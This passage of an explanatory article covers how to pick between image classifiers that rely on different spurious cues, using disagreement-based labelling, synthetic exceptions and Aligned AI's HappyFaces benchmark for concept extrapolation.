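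Labelling only the pictures on which the heads disagree may not reveal that none of the candidates is the right model. When two heads give different answers in a two-class task, one of them must be right, so the better head always scores at least 50% on those pictures. A score close to 50% suggests that neither head uses the intended cue. Even a clear winner needs a further test on a random labelled sample from the new setting, because both heads may be wrong about pictures on which they agree. Daniels and colleagues also warn that heads can learn to disagree using unrelated features while still fitting the training labels. If every candidate fails the test, the investigator has to retrain with a different network, different unlabelled pictures or a region marked by hand.

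### When no available picture separates the cues

If the cues always occur together, there are no pictures that separate them for anyone to label. If exceptions exist but are rare, collecting more unlabelled pictures may be enough to find one. When 1 picture in 1,000 is an exception, a random sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the models already differ, ranking the pictures by how much the models disagree should bring the exception near the top, so nobody has to label all 3,000.

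If no exceptions are available, an investigator can make them, for example by pasting a cow onto sand, although the edges of the pasted animal may introduce a new cue. The investigator can also train the models without a separate set of unfamiliar pictures, using a gradient penalty or the method in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), and then choose between them by inspecting their heat maps on the training pictures.

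If the cues also always appear together in use, both models will be equally accurate and the choice between them will have little effect on the results. This is hard to know in advance, because the classifier may encounter a cow on sand even if the collection contains none.

### When the meaning of the label is undecided

Sometimes the person choosing a model has not decided what the label means. Aligned AI built the HappyFaces dataset around this problem and introduced it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each picture shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled pictures, the word is always "HAPPY" on smiling faces and "SAD" on the others. The correct label for an unsmiling face with "HAPPY" written across it depends on whether the user wants to classify expressions or text.

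The task is to learn both classifiers from the labelled pictures and an unlabelled set that includes pictures where the expression and the word conflict, and then ask a person which one they want. This is more efficient than asking about each difficult picture separately, because one answer settles every conflict.

The benchmark averages the accuracy of the two classifiers. If both learned to read the text, the score would be 75%, because the classifier meant to identify the word would always be right and the one meant to identify the expression would be right half the time. Aligned AI's own method, then unpublished, scored 92.5% when 10% of the unlabelled pictures were conflicting.

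One reader asked what would stop people from cropping the pictures to show only the face or only the word. Another replied that this would be cheating on the benchmark, but that a customer would want a supplier to use such knowledge in a real product. If the user knows which cue is intended and it always appears in the same place, cropping is simpler than training several models and choosing between them. Cropping does not work when the cues cover the same pixels.
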